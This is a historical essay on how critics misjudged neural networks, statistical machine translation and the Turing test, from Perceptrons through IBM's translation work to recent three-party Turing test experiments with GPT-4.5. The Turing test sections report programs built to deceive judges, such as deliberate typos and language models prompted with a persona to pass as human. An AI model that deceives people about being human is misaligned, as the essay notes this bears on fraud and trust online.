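The book's tone encouraged readers to interpret it more broadly. Minsky and Papert dismissed most earlier writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", and they wanted to dispel what they saw as a mystique about storing knowledge throughout a network. Block complained in 1970 that they had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure. Bernard Widrow, who had led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks his group had been studying.

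Few others made that distinction. Most of the field had turned to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. In 1976 two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, counted the absence of a competing theory as evidence for the symbolic approach. Papert wrote in 1988 that AI researchers had taken the book "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad", although more than half of it reported things that perceptrons could do. His part in the legend amused him, and Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* retells it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences.

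Some teaching materials still repeat the short version of this history. A Hofstra University course slide reads "Computational Geometry proof starts a 20 year hiatus in Artificial Intelligence", even though symbolic AI flourished for much of that time. The university textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* claims that *Perceptrons* "nearly killed" neural network research, but also points out that the book's proofs covered only single-layer perceptrons and that the decline had several causes.

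### Why the field declined

The decline seems to have begun before the book came out. Widrow's group and another at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had both given up neural networks by about 1966, three years earlier. Widrow said that his group "tried, and tried, and tried" to train more than one layer and never succeeded, while the same mathematics was working well in antennas and telephone lines. Charles Rosen of SRI described the same obstacle and added that the money was running out. Minsky's objections were already well known by then, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed agreed that the objections had done some damage, but both groups had also run into the training problem themselves.

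Funding had also begun to shift toward symbolic AI before 1969. The Office of Naval Research could offer a project $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, backed symbolic AI and could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office said that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more funding "well before" the book appeared. Papert later admitted that some of his and Minsky's drive came from seeing money go to neural network projects they considered misguided. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a sailing accident in 1971.

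Weak hardware is a good explanation for why nobody built a large neural network in 1970. The Mark I perceptron filled a room, and a commenter on *the perceptron controversy* argues that special circuit boards for training neural networks would have been possible but far too expensive. But weak hardware does not explain why researchers failed to train small networks, since a network that computes XOR needs only a handful of units.

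Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the book came to look decisive because symbolic AI had won the funding, the institutions and the authority to define what the book meant. This explains well why people took the theorems to prove more than they covered. But Olazaran's approach treats the winning side's technical superiority only as a result of the dispute, so it tends to understate technical failure. The interviews suggest that people left mainly because they lacked a training method, and that shrinking budgets made it harder to stay.

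The book probably did more to keep people away afterwards. Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that it had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. He partly blamed its thoroughness, saying, "We didn't leave anything for students to do". Stephen Grossberg, who continued to study neural networks, remembered Minsky and Papert being indifferent and hostile while he was a professor at MIT between 1967 and 1975. Research held up better in Europe, though mainly in neuroscience and psychology. According to the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, by the early 1980s a leading American handbook of AI classified perceptrons under pattern recognition and devoted most of its pages on vision and learning to symbolic methods.

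### The revival

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train hidden units that Paul Werbos had described in a 1974 thesis. Backpropagation replaces each unit's abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. It runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output and works backwards. To find a hidden unit's contribution to the error, it multiplies the error of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the slope of the hidden unit's curve. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

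In the 1988 edition of their book, in a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Minsky and Papert kept to their conjecture that "no such procedures will work very well on large-scale nets", except on problems of "low order in some appropriate sense". This judgement was firmer than their 1969 one because a training method now existed and they predicted that it would not scale.

Neural networks remained unfashionable through much of the 1990s and 2000s, largely for newer reasons. They were slow to train, and rival methods often did as well or better on the small datasets of the time. Early in 2012 Yann LeCun, who had pioneered neural networks for vision, withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference because the reviewers gave it such low scores. A machine learning conference accepted it that year.

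That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network had about 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers, and they trained it with backpropagation. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. One could still defend the 1988 conjecture by saying that recognising photographs is a low-order problem after all, but the conjecture predicts nothing if every success counts as low order.

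Minsky and Papert's 1988 judgement is therefore a documented blind spot. They underestimated deeper networks with a new training method by judging them with the idea of order, which came from their sound analysis of one-layer networks. The link to the wider neglect of the 1970s is only plausible, because the researchers who gave up had good reasons of their own and most of them left before their book appeared. The only connection to LeCun's reviewers in 2012 is that they came later. Meanwhile, machine translation researchers had similarly rejected statistical methods after a sound argument about a simple model of grammar.

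## Statistical methods in linguistics and machine translation

In 1949 the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that computers could use statistics to translate, treating a foreign text as a message in code. Two later arguments seemed to rule this out. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics cannot distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that good translation requires knowledge of the world that no computer could have. Both were largely right about the methods of their day. When researchers at IBM revived Weaver's idea in 1987, a reviewer told them that the field had rejected it decades earlier.

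### Chomsky's two sentences

In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky compared two strings of the same five words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Neither means anything, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. Chomsky reasonably assumed that nobody had ever uttered either string or any part of one. He concluded that "in any statistical model for grammaticalness" both would be equally remote from English.

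A bigram model, which predicts each word from the word before it, shows what Chomsky had in mind. To build one, a programmer counts pairs of words in a large body of text. The estimated probability that "ideas" follows "green" is the number of times "green ideas" occurs, divided by the number of times "green" occurs. The probability of a whole sentence is a product:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | wₙ₋₁)

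Here p(w₂ | w₁) means the probability of the word w₂ when the word before it is w₁. Suppose "green" occurs 5,000 times in the text but is never followed by "ideas". The estimate of p(ideas | green) is then 0/5,000, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Chomsky's strings consist entirely of unseen pairs, so this model gives both a probability of zero.

Chomsky's mistake was to extend this result to every statistical model. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that the argument silently assumes that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. Statisticians already knew how to avoid that. A technique called smoothing sets aside some probability for unseen events, and I. J. Good had published a method that he credited to Turing in 1953, four years before Chomsky's book. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's research on speech recognition,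 describes another method in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). Applied to pairs of words, it mixes the frequency of the pair with the frequency of the second word alone:

p(ideas | green) = λ₂ × f(ideas | green) + λ₁ × f(ideas)

The f terms are frequencies in the text, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights that add up to 1. The result is above zero as long as "ideas" occurs anywhere in the text.

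But this kind of smoothing doesn't separate Chomsky's two strings. If the text contains none of their pairs, the first term is always zero, and each string's probability depends only on how common its five words are. Both strings have the same five words, so their probabilities are equal. Chomsky's conclusion therefore holds for some models that avoid his assumption, and refuting it took a model that could generalise from pairs in the text to similar pairs that weren't in it.

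Pereira used a model with hidden classes of words. It calculates the probability of the next word like this:

p(wᵢ | wᵢ₋₁) = Σ p(c | wᵢ₋₁) × p(wᵢ | c), summed over all classes c

The previous word makes some classes more likely, and each class makes some next words more likely. A training procedure learns the classes from the text, starting with a guess and adjusting the probabilities until they fit the text well. If words such as "new" and "green" tend to come before the same kinds of word, they will make the same classes more likely, so "green ideas" can get a fair probability even if only "new ideas" appears in the text. The model is also much smaller than a full table of word pairs, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 words, while a model with 16 classes needs about 320,000.

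Pereira trained a very simple statistical model, with 16 classes, on newspaper text. It rated "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse order, a distinction Chomsky had said no statistical model could make.

The calculation covers one pair of strings, and a probability is not a judgement of grammar. A long grammatical sentence about an obscure subject can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, lists another of Chomsky's objections, that "New York" is more common in text than "Dayton, Ohio" for reasons that have nothing to do with language. This is a serious objection to using probability as a theory of grammar, but it matters much less for translation, where it helps to know which phrase is more likely. Linguists kept arguing about the theory of grammar long after engineers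 had adopted statistical methods. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, respond to a then-recent proposal to base a theory of grammar on the probabilities of strings.

Few people separated the two questions at the time. According to Manning, Chomsky's remarks ended interest in probabilistic methods for syntax. In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the notion of the probability of a sentence useless. Ney (2013), a researcher in speech recognition and translation, says most experts in language processing and AI believed this. Chomsky was still making a related argument against ChatGPT in 2023.

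### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s. His best-known argument, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), is based on a children's story reprinted in *Five Generations of MT*. In the story, little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen."

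In English, a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where a small child plays, and many languages have separate words for the two. Grammar does not help to choose between them, because both are nouns and both fit the sentence, and a dictionary only lists both meanings. Readers choose the enclosure because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could make this choice the way readers do. He considered giving the machine an encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, but dismissed the idea as hopeless because people know far too many facts for anyone to write them all down.

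Bar-Hillel's argument held for the programs of 1960, which relied on dictionaries and rules of grammar. But it claims both that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that a computer cannot get that knowledge. The second claim assumes that people would have to enter the facts by hand, and Bar-Hillel did not show that a machine could never learn enough of them from text.

Bar-Hillel also criticised the "overestimation of statistics" in a section of *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey to which his argument was an appendix. He was not against using computers in translation, and wrote in the same survey that commercial translation done partly by machine was attainable in the near future. But Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted that the quality of fully automatic translation, even for scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human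 translators". He described this as the view of a small but apparently growing minority. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of the critique and thought it too well known to repeat.

The US agencies that paid for the research then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, to assess it. ALPAC's 1966 report found that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, according to *Machine Translation*, a brief history by John Hutchins. The committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future and no reason to invest more in it, but it recommended building aids for human translators, such as automatic dictionaries, and continuing to fund basic research in computational linguistics.

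ALPAC's objection to machine translation was economic, and it did not say that machine translation was impossible. Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist who favoured translation based on meaning and knowledge, makes this point in *Stone Soup and the French Room* (1994), where he writes that machine translation at the time could not compete with people at the same quality. The company Systran later answered the economic objection by finding customers who would pay for rougher translations. Citing ALPAC as proof that a new method could not work was a mistake, because the report was about costs and did not settle the scientific question.

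### How IBM's system learned to translate

Jelinek nearly became a linguist. As a student at MIT, he sat in on Chomsky's lectures with his wife and asked Chomsky about changing fields, but his adviser insisted that he finish his doctorate in information theory first. He joined IBM's speech recognition group in 1972. When the group needed a model of ordinary English, the linguist Stan Petrick told them not to worry, because he would "just make a little grammar". Petrick never made one, and the group instead counted sequences of three words and used smoothing for sequences they hadn't seen.

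In 1987 the group began to apply the same method to translating French into English. They imagined that every French sentence had started as an English one and that something had garbled it on the way. To translate a French sentence F, the system looks for the English sentence E that makes this product as large as possible:

P(E) × P(F | E)

P(E) is the probability that someone would write the English sentence E, so it is higher for good English. P(F | E) is the probability that a translator given E would produce the French sentence F, so it is higher for English sentences with the right content. By Bayes' theorem, the E with the largest product of these two probabilities is the most probable English original, given F.

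To estimate P(F | E) the researchers needed many sentences in both languages. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988), in *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, used a version containing 30 million words. The text shows which sentences correspond, but not which words do. Their paper explains how a computer can work that out:

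1. For each French word, give every word in the matching English sentence an equal share of the credit. True translations gain credit again and again, while other words appear only by accident.
2. Correct for common words. Otherwise "the" would look like the best translation of almost everything, because it occurs in nearly every English sentence.
3. Use these rough estimates to guess which English words came from which French words in each pair of sentences.
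4. Count the matches, calculate new probabilities from the counts, and repeat from step 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) presented a refined version two years later, which also estimated how many French words each English word tends to produce and how far words move within the sentence. In one experiment the researchers estimated 81 million numbers from 40,000 pairs of sentences, starting from the assumption that any of 9,000 French words was equally likely to translate any English one. In the results, "the" usually became "le" (probability 0.610) or "la" (0.178). The most likely translation of "hear" was "bravo", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" when French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

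The same paper describes a test that bears on Chomsky's argument. The researchers took 38 English sentences of ten words or fewer, jumbled the words, and used a model based on three-word sequences to find the most probable order. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and put 8 more in an order that kept the meaning. Its versions of the other 6 were garbage, and the researchers had no doubt that it would have done worse on longer sentences. Still, the model usually picked a good order without any rules of grammar.

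### The review of March 1988

The group submitted its first results to the 1988 meeting of COLING, a leading computational linguistics conference, in Budapest. Jelinek printed part of an anonymous review, dated 1 March 1988, at the end of his 2009 recollections. The reviewer acknowledged that Weaver had proposed the statistical approach in 1949 but wrote that it "was universally recognized as mistaken by 1950", citing a 1986 history of machine translation by Hutchins. The reviewer also wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science", and judged the paper to be beyond the scope of the conference.

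Jelinek calls this a "rejection review", but COLING accepted the paper, which appears in the first volume of the Budapest proceedings. In *Statistical Methods Gaining Ground*, Whitecomb (1992) recalls that Della Pietra, one of the authors, apologised at length during the presentation for not having used any linguistics. Jelinek does not explain why the organisers accepted the paper or what any other reviewers thought.

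The reviewer's history was also wrong, because although people did abandon the statistical approach, they did not do so universally or within a year. Hutchins (1995) writes that the first researchers turned to statistical methods as well as crude dictionary lookup in the early 1950s. Wilks quotes a 1956 article that still raised the question of how to use the statistical redundancy of language in machine translation.

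The reviewer treated the fate of Weaver's proposal as proof that the approach was mistaken, though there were better reasons to be sceptical. The project was less than a year old, and the group admitted in its paper that it could not yet show a single translated sentence. The group also wrote that the only way to answer the many weighty objections was to build a machine that translated satisfactorily. A reviewer could fairly have told the group to come back when it had built one.

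Brown and colleagues argued in their 1990 paper that the attempts made in Weaver's time had failed mainly because computers were weak and little text existed in machine-readable form. By their estimate, computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950. The team also had about 100 million words of the Canadian debates in English, with the French versions. Statistical methods had already worked in speech recognition, where IBM had developed the techniques it was now applying to translation.

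The link between the earlier rejection and the later underestimate is documented and unusually direct, because the reviewer gave that rejection as a reason for dismissing the new system. The judgement that the approach was mistaken proved too pessimistic within two decades. In the mid-2000s, MIT Technology Review's *Repetez en anglais, s'il vous plait* reported that statistical systems from Google, the University of Southern California and IBM had taken the top places in US government tests of translation from Chinese and Arabic. The remark that brute force is not science is harder to test, since a method can work well without explaining anything.

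The review does not show that Chomsky, Bar-Hillel or ALPAC caused the mistake. The excerpt Jelinek printed mentions none of them, and all three came after 1950. Chomsky could plausibly have influenced the reviewer, since experts had widely accepted his view of probability, but there is no sign that ALPAC did.

### The argument after 1988

Opinion turned quickly. In June 1992, the theme of the main conference on methods in machine translation, held in Montreal, was the contest between statistics and linguistic rules. Robert Mercer of IBM predicted there that rule-based methods would be "on the scrapheap five years from now". Wilks spoke for the rule-based side and, according to Whitecomb, pointed out that the problem of the box in the pen was still unsolved.

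Wilks was mostly right about the system IBM had at the time. In unpublished government tests, it did significantly worse than Systran's French-English program. The share of sentences it translated acceptably had levelled off at around 40%, and IBM had then begun to add word tables, grammatical information and other linguistic aids. Wilks compared this to the folk tale of stone soup, in which a traveller claims to make soup from a stone but all the flavour comes from ingredients other people add. IBM soon caught up, and according to Al-Onaizan (1999), IBM's project reached and slightly exceeded the quality of commercial systems in the early 1990s. But Mercer's deadline was too optimistic. Knoblock (1996) introduced a debate in which Sergei Nirenburg still maintained that translation was too complex for statistics and that a pure knowledge-based approach would eventually win.

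The tests had also changed. ALPAC had compared machines with human translators on quality and cost. In *Whether Something Works*, the media scholar Christine Mitchell argues that the new tests of the early 1990s mostly compared machines with one another, and that developers expected users to learn to work with "crummy" output. Beating Systran therefore did not refute Bar-Hillel's prediction about human-quality translation, and in 2018 experts were still arguing over claims that machines had matched human translators.

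Wilks's predictions were less successful. In the printed version of the talk, he said he had never believed Chomsky's arguments, but he explicitly sided with Bar-Hillel. He argued that good translation would ultimately need representations of knowledge, and he asked whether anyone could really imagine summarising a text or answering questions "by purely statistical methods". He also gave the example "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". To translate this into a language with grammatical gender, a translator has to know that it was probably the women who fell, and Wilks could not imagine how any serious statistical method would get this right.

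He saw a possible solution but thought it impractical. A model that could take account of 75,000 words at a time, he wrote, could trivially generate whole novels, but three words seemed to be the realistic limit. This limit was reasonable for a model that has to count every sequence, because almost every long sequence is new. Today's language models are neural networks that learn which words and contexts are alike, as Pereira's classes did on a tiny scale, and can use far more than three words of context. They now summarise texts and answer questions for a great many people.

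These networks may well represent knowledge, and Bar-Hillel and Wilks may therefore have been right about what translation requires. Wilks left open that the best system might start from statistics and work out useful symbolic structures for itself, but he doubted that purely statistical methods could summarise texts or answer questions. If a network that gets its knowledge by training on text counts as purely statistical, his doubt is a second documented blind spot, this one explicitly based on Bar-Hillel's argument. The doubt was mild, though, because he put it as a question and conceded that a large enough body of text might in principle cover any phenomenon.

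## The Loebner Prize and the Turing test

Evaluators can compare a machine's translation with a human one, but an open conversation has no correct version to compare against. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed using a human judge instead. He began with a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in other rooms and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to pass for her. Turing then asked how well a digital computer could play the man's part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and offered the game as a more precise replacement.

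In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person of either sex. Turing predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes. Contest organisers later turned this forecast into a pass mark of fooling 30% of the judges. French (2000) points out in *The Turing Test* that failing the test proves nothing about a machine's intelligence, since many people would also fail if they had to play the computer's part.

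### The contest of 1991

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, and a smaller prize each year for the most human-like entry. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee, which included Weizenbaum. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, was one of the referees, and his *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) describes the day in detail.

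The committee knew that no program of the time had any chance in an unrestricted conversation, so it made the test much easier. Each program and each human participant had a single topic. Judges had to keep to that topic and talk as they would to a stranger, without "trickery or guile". The committee recruited judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. It had planned for six programs and four human participants, with about 15 minutes for each conversation. Rented computers failed, which left only two human participants, and the committee cut the conversations to about seven minutes to meet the reporters' deadlines.

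Each of the ten judges ranked all eight partners from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. On average, the two real people ranked highest, but the judges mistook a program for a person in eight of 60 judgements. Five of those errors involved the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose declared topic was "whimsical conversation". Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a program. At least one of them thought that no human could know so much about the subject.

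PC Therapist relied on ELIZA's methods of spotting keywords and repeating the user's words. When a judge mentioned the weather and asked for a joke, it produced a stock remark about the weather and then repeated part of the judge's message as a question. When the same judge later asked a question ending in "aren't you?", the program's reply ended in "aren't i?" On most topics this would have exposed the program, but in whimsical conversation nonsense can seem deliberate. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have identified the program as a machine. Weintraub made two suggestions that the rules prohibited, the first of which was to type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later.

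Shieber named the strategy "parry's finesse", after PARRY, an earlier program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists who read transcripts could not tell PARRY from real patients, probably because people expect a paranoid patient to give irrelevant answers. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by announcing a model of an autistic child that needed only an ordinary typewriter because it never responded.

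### What the critics rejected

After the contest Epstein said he had learned that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber called this conclusion dubious and wrote that a prize that misleads scientists into drawing it does little to promote the field. He compared the contest with a prize for human-powered flight, which the industrialist Henry Kremer set up in 1959 and a team won in 1977. Kremer's prize worked because the basic science already existed and the goal was just out of reach. Shieber then imagined an annual flight prize founded in 1492. The first winner straps springs to his shoes, and everyone else builds bigger springs, because a year is too short to invent the wing. After 25 years the head of the committee announces little progress, although Leonardo da Vinci has spent some of that time studying how birds fly.

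The Loebner record was a poor guide to AI as a whole because serious researchers mostly stayed away. The entries showed what amateurs could do with keyword tricks in a year. Anyone who took them as a sample of the field's best work would have missed progress elsewhere, including the statistical language models that IBM was building at the time.

Others objected to Turing's test itself. Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, argued that it is a badly designed experiment because success means finding no difference. If a judge cannot tell the machine from the person, the machine may be intelligent, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. The test also cannot measure partial progress, since a machine that seems human in nine answers out of ten will usually lose. Worse, it rewards deception. One program that won the Loebner Prize deliberately mistyped words, then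 backspaced to correct them at human speed. Hayes and Ford said that passing would take "an artificial con artist", and they wanted the test moved from textbooks to history books.

Marvin Minsky publicly offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to end the competition. In 2000, French wrote that few serious scholars of the Turing test took the competition seriously. Some did defend the test itself, if not the prize. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) defended the inability to tell a machine from a person as a scientific criterion.

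The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, but the programs remained weak. Strickland (2008), in *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short*, reported that none of the five finalists in the 2008 contest fooled 30% of the judges, although several came close and each fooled at least one. Three of that year's judges were philosophers, who usually needed only a couple of questions to tell the programs from the humans. Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009), in *Turing's Imitation Game*, wrote that the best machines were "still not even close" to anything that could be called even vaguely intelligent.

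In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program, Eugene Goostman, had finally passed the Turing test. At an event at the Royal Society in London, it had convinced 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Critics dismissed the announcement within days. The 30% threshold for passing came from a forecast by Turing, who never offered it as a definition of success. The character also relied on the same trick as PARRY, because a boy writing in a second language has an excuse for bad grammar, ignorance and changes of subject.

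The field concluded that tests based on fooling people in short conversations reward tricks and measure little. This was a sound conclusion about that kind of test, but it gave no reason to think that machines would never converse well. Critics who wanted to measure progress began to look for a test that programs could not pass with tricks.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test and named it after Terry Winograd, whose work on language in the early 1970s supplied the first example. The machine reads a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun and chooses between two possible meanings. Without a conversation, it cannot change the subject, and the test needs no judge because anyone can check the answer.

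Here is one of the best-known schemas:

1. The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?
2. The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small. What is too small?

The answer to the first question is the trophy, and the answer to the second is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either noun in both sentences. A rule that picks the first noun, or the one more common in print, gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. To get both right, a reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. Bar-Hillel's box in the pen required the same sort of knowledge about sizes.

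Levesque and his colleagues also tried to choose sentences that a program could not resolve simply by counting words in a large body of text. At first the test looked as hard as they had hoped. In a 2016 contest, the best program answered 58% of the pronoun questions correctly.

Progress was quick once researchers used large neural networks pretrained on large amounts of text. Bowman reports that on the Winograd schemas in SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, Google's BERT of 2018 scored slightly worse than chance, while Microsoft's DeBERTa of 2020 reached 96%. The two models are so similar in design that researchers could usually run an analysis written for BERT on DeBERTa unchanged. Someone who tested only BERT in 2021 would have reported that language models cannot solve these problems, a conclusion that was two years out of date.

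A score of 96% does not prove that DeBERTa reasons about trophies as people do, because a network can learn subtler regularities than word counts capture, and some of them may give the right answer for the wrong reason. But PC Therapist succeeded because judges were generous and its whimsical character made wrong answers look right, and neither explanation applies to DeBERTa's score.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

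By then few AI researchers were still interested in the original test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran it properly on language models. In their first experiment, each interrogator talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5. In a later controlled version, GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and ELIZA again passed 22% of the time, according to *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025).

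Turing's game has three players, which makes it harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90% of the time. Jones and Bergen circulated their three-party results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment.

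They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one who seemed human. The analysis covers 1,023 rounds, with a median of eight messages each.

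Some of the models received only background, such as recent news, and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. The table shows how often interrogators judged the machine, not the person, to be human. Random guessing would give 50%.

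| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These results partly answer Hayes and Ford's complaint about experiments that find no difference. Careless interrogators would produce a score near 50% for any machine, but these interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine about three times in four. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored well above 50% in both groups, so the interrogators detected a difference between it and the people it played against, but they usually took that difference as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

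Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations, because five minutes might have been too short to identify the machine. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. When the models used the persona, interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. They chose ELIZA in 17%. GPT-5's lead over its human opponents was only marginally significant, but the extra time did not help people find the machine. The same team ran this replication with the same persona, and the participants again had no special training and no reward for being right.

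### What the machines were good at

The interrogators rarely tested intelligence in the ordinary sense. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style, such as a typing error. By 2025, one of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something any AI should know. The same reasoning had misled the judges who suspected Cynthia Clay in 1991, because the programs of that time knew nothing about Shakespeare.

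The persona therefore helped by making the models seem less capable. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models were winning because they made mistakes as a person would, and that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The lowest scores in the table support this. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can answer questions on almost any subject and ELIZA can answer none. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. A test that cannot separate these two programs is a bad measure of general ability, much as the critics of the 1990s had argued.

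But simple tricks do not fully explain GPT-4.5's success. Jones and Bergen point out that in a three-party game a machine must seem more human than the real person on the other half of the screen, not just plausible, and usually to someone who has asked about that person's day, opinions and feelings. In 1991 the judges ranked both humans above every program on average, even though the rules protected the programs from awkward questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask anything.

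The models' use of a persona is a more serious objection. Without it, both models did much worse, and the undergraduates could usually identify the machine. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA, whose script a person also wrote. That is a fair answer to the charge of cheating, but the models still depend on a person to work out what will seem human, and Bergen accepts this limit.

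### Had the test been rightly abandoned?

*Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes three reactions to results like these. Some people think language models have passed the Turing test and that passing is a sign of intelligence. Others agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent. They often draw on the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person answering questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. A third group denies that any model has passed. Rapaport thinks educated people do not yet generally accept that the test has been passed, although ordinary users already treat chatbots as if they were intelligent.

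Rapaport explains much of the disagreement by the kind of judge people have in mind. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and accepts the machine if nothing seems wrong. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for missing abilities, and language models have generally not satisfied such judges. Since there are many versions of the test, Rapaport would rather ask whether a system passes many of them consistently, with many judges. Jones and Bergen have not shown that a system can do this, and they suggest trying experts and people who have practised as judges. However, it would be unfair to require expert judges for Turing's own test, because Turing said in 1952 that the jury "should not be expert about machines".

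One explanation for the muted response is that researchers had been right to abandon the test. This is convincing if the question is how intelligent a machine is. By 2025, programming, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers provided far more direct evidence of that, and casual conversation added little. French had already argued in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012) that computers should interact with people rather than imitate them.

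The other explanation is that the test's bad reputation hid a real change. It is right that machines got better at imitating people. Within a few years, interrogators went from spotting the machine nine times in ten to choosing it over a real person in most games. Anyone who dismissed the result as another Eugene Goostman would miss this improvement, which matters for fraud and for trust between strangers online, whether or not GPT-4.5 understands anything. Rapaport similarly argues that the social and moral problems of taking a chatbot's output at face value do not depend on whether it has passed the test. But most experts seem to have thought the change unimportant, and there is little sign that the test's reputation led them to deny it.

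### Did the Loebner record cause low forecasts?

People who despised the contest did not necessarily expect slow progress. Douglas Lenat, who was building a huge database of common-sense facts, dismissed the Loebner competition almost out of hand, according to Discover (1992). Yet he expected his own program to have 10 million facts by 1994, and then to hold conversations and learn by reading. Epstein saw little progress since ELIZA, but he belonged to a group of organisers who were "confident" that a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Shieber was more cautious and thought that a direct attempt on a valid test was out of the question "for a long time". His judgement holds up well, since three decades is a long time.

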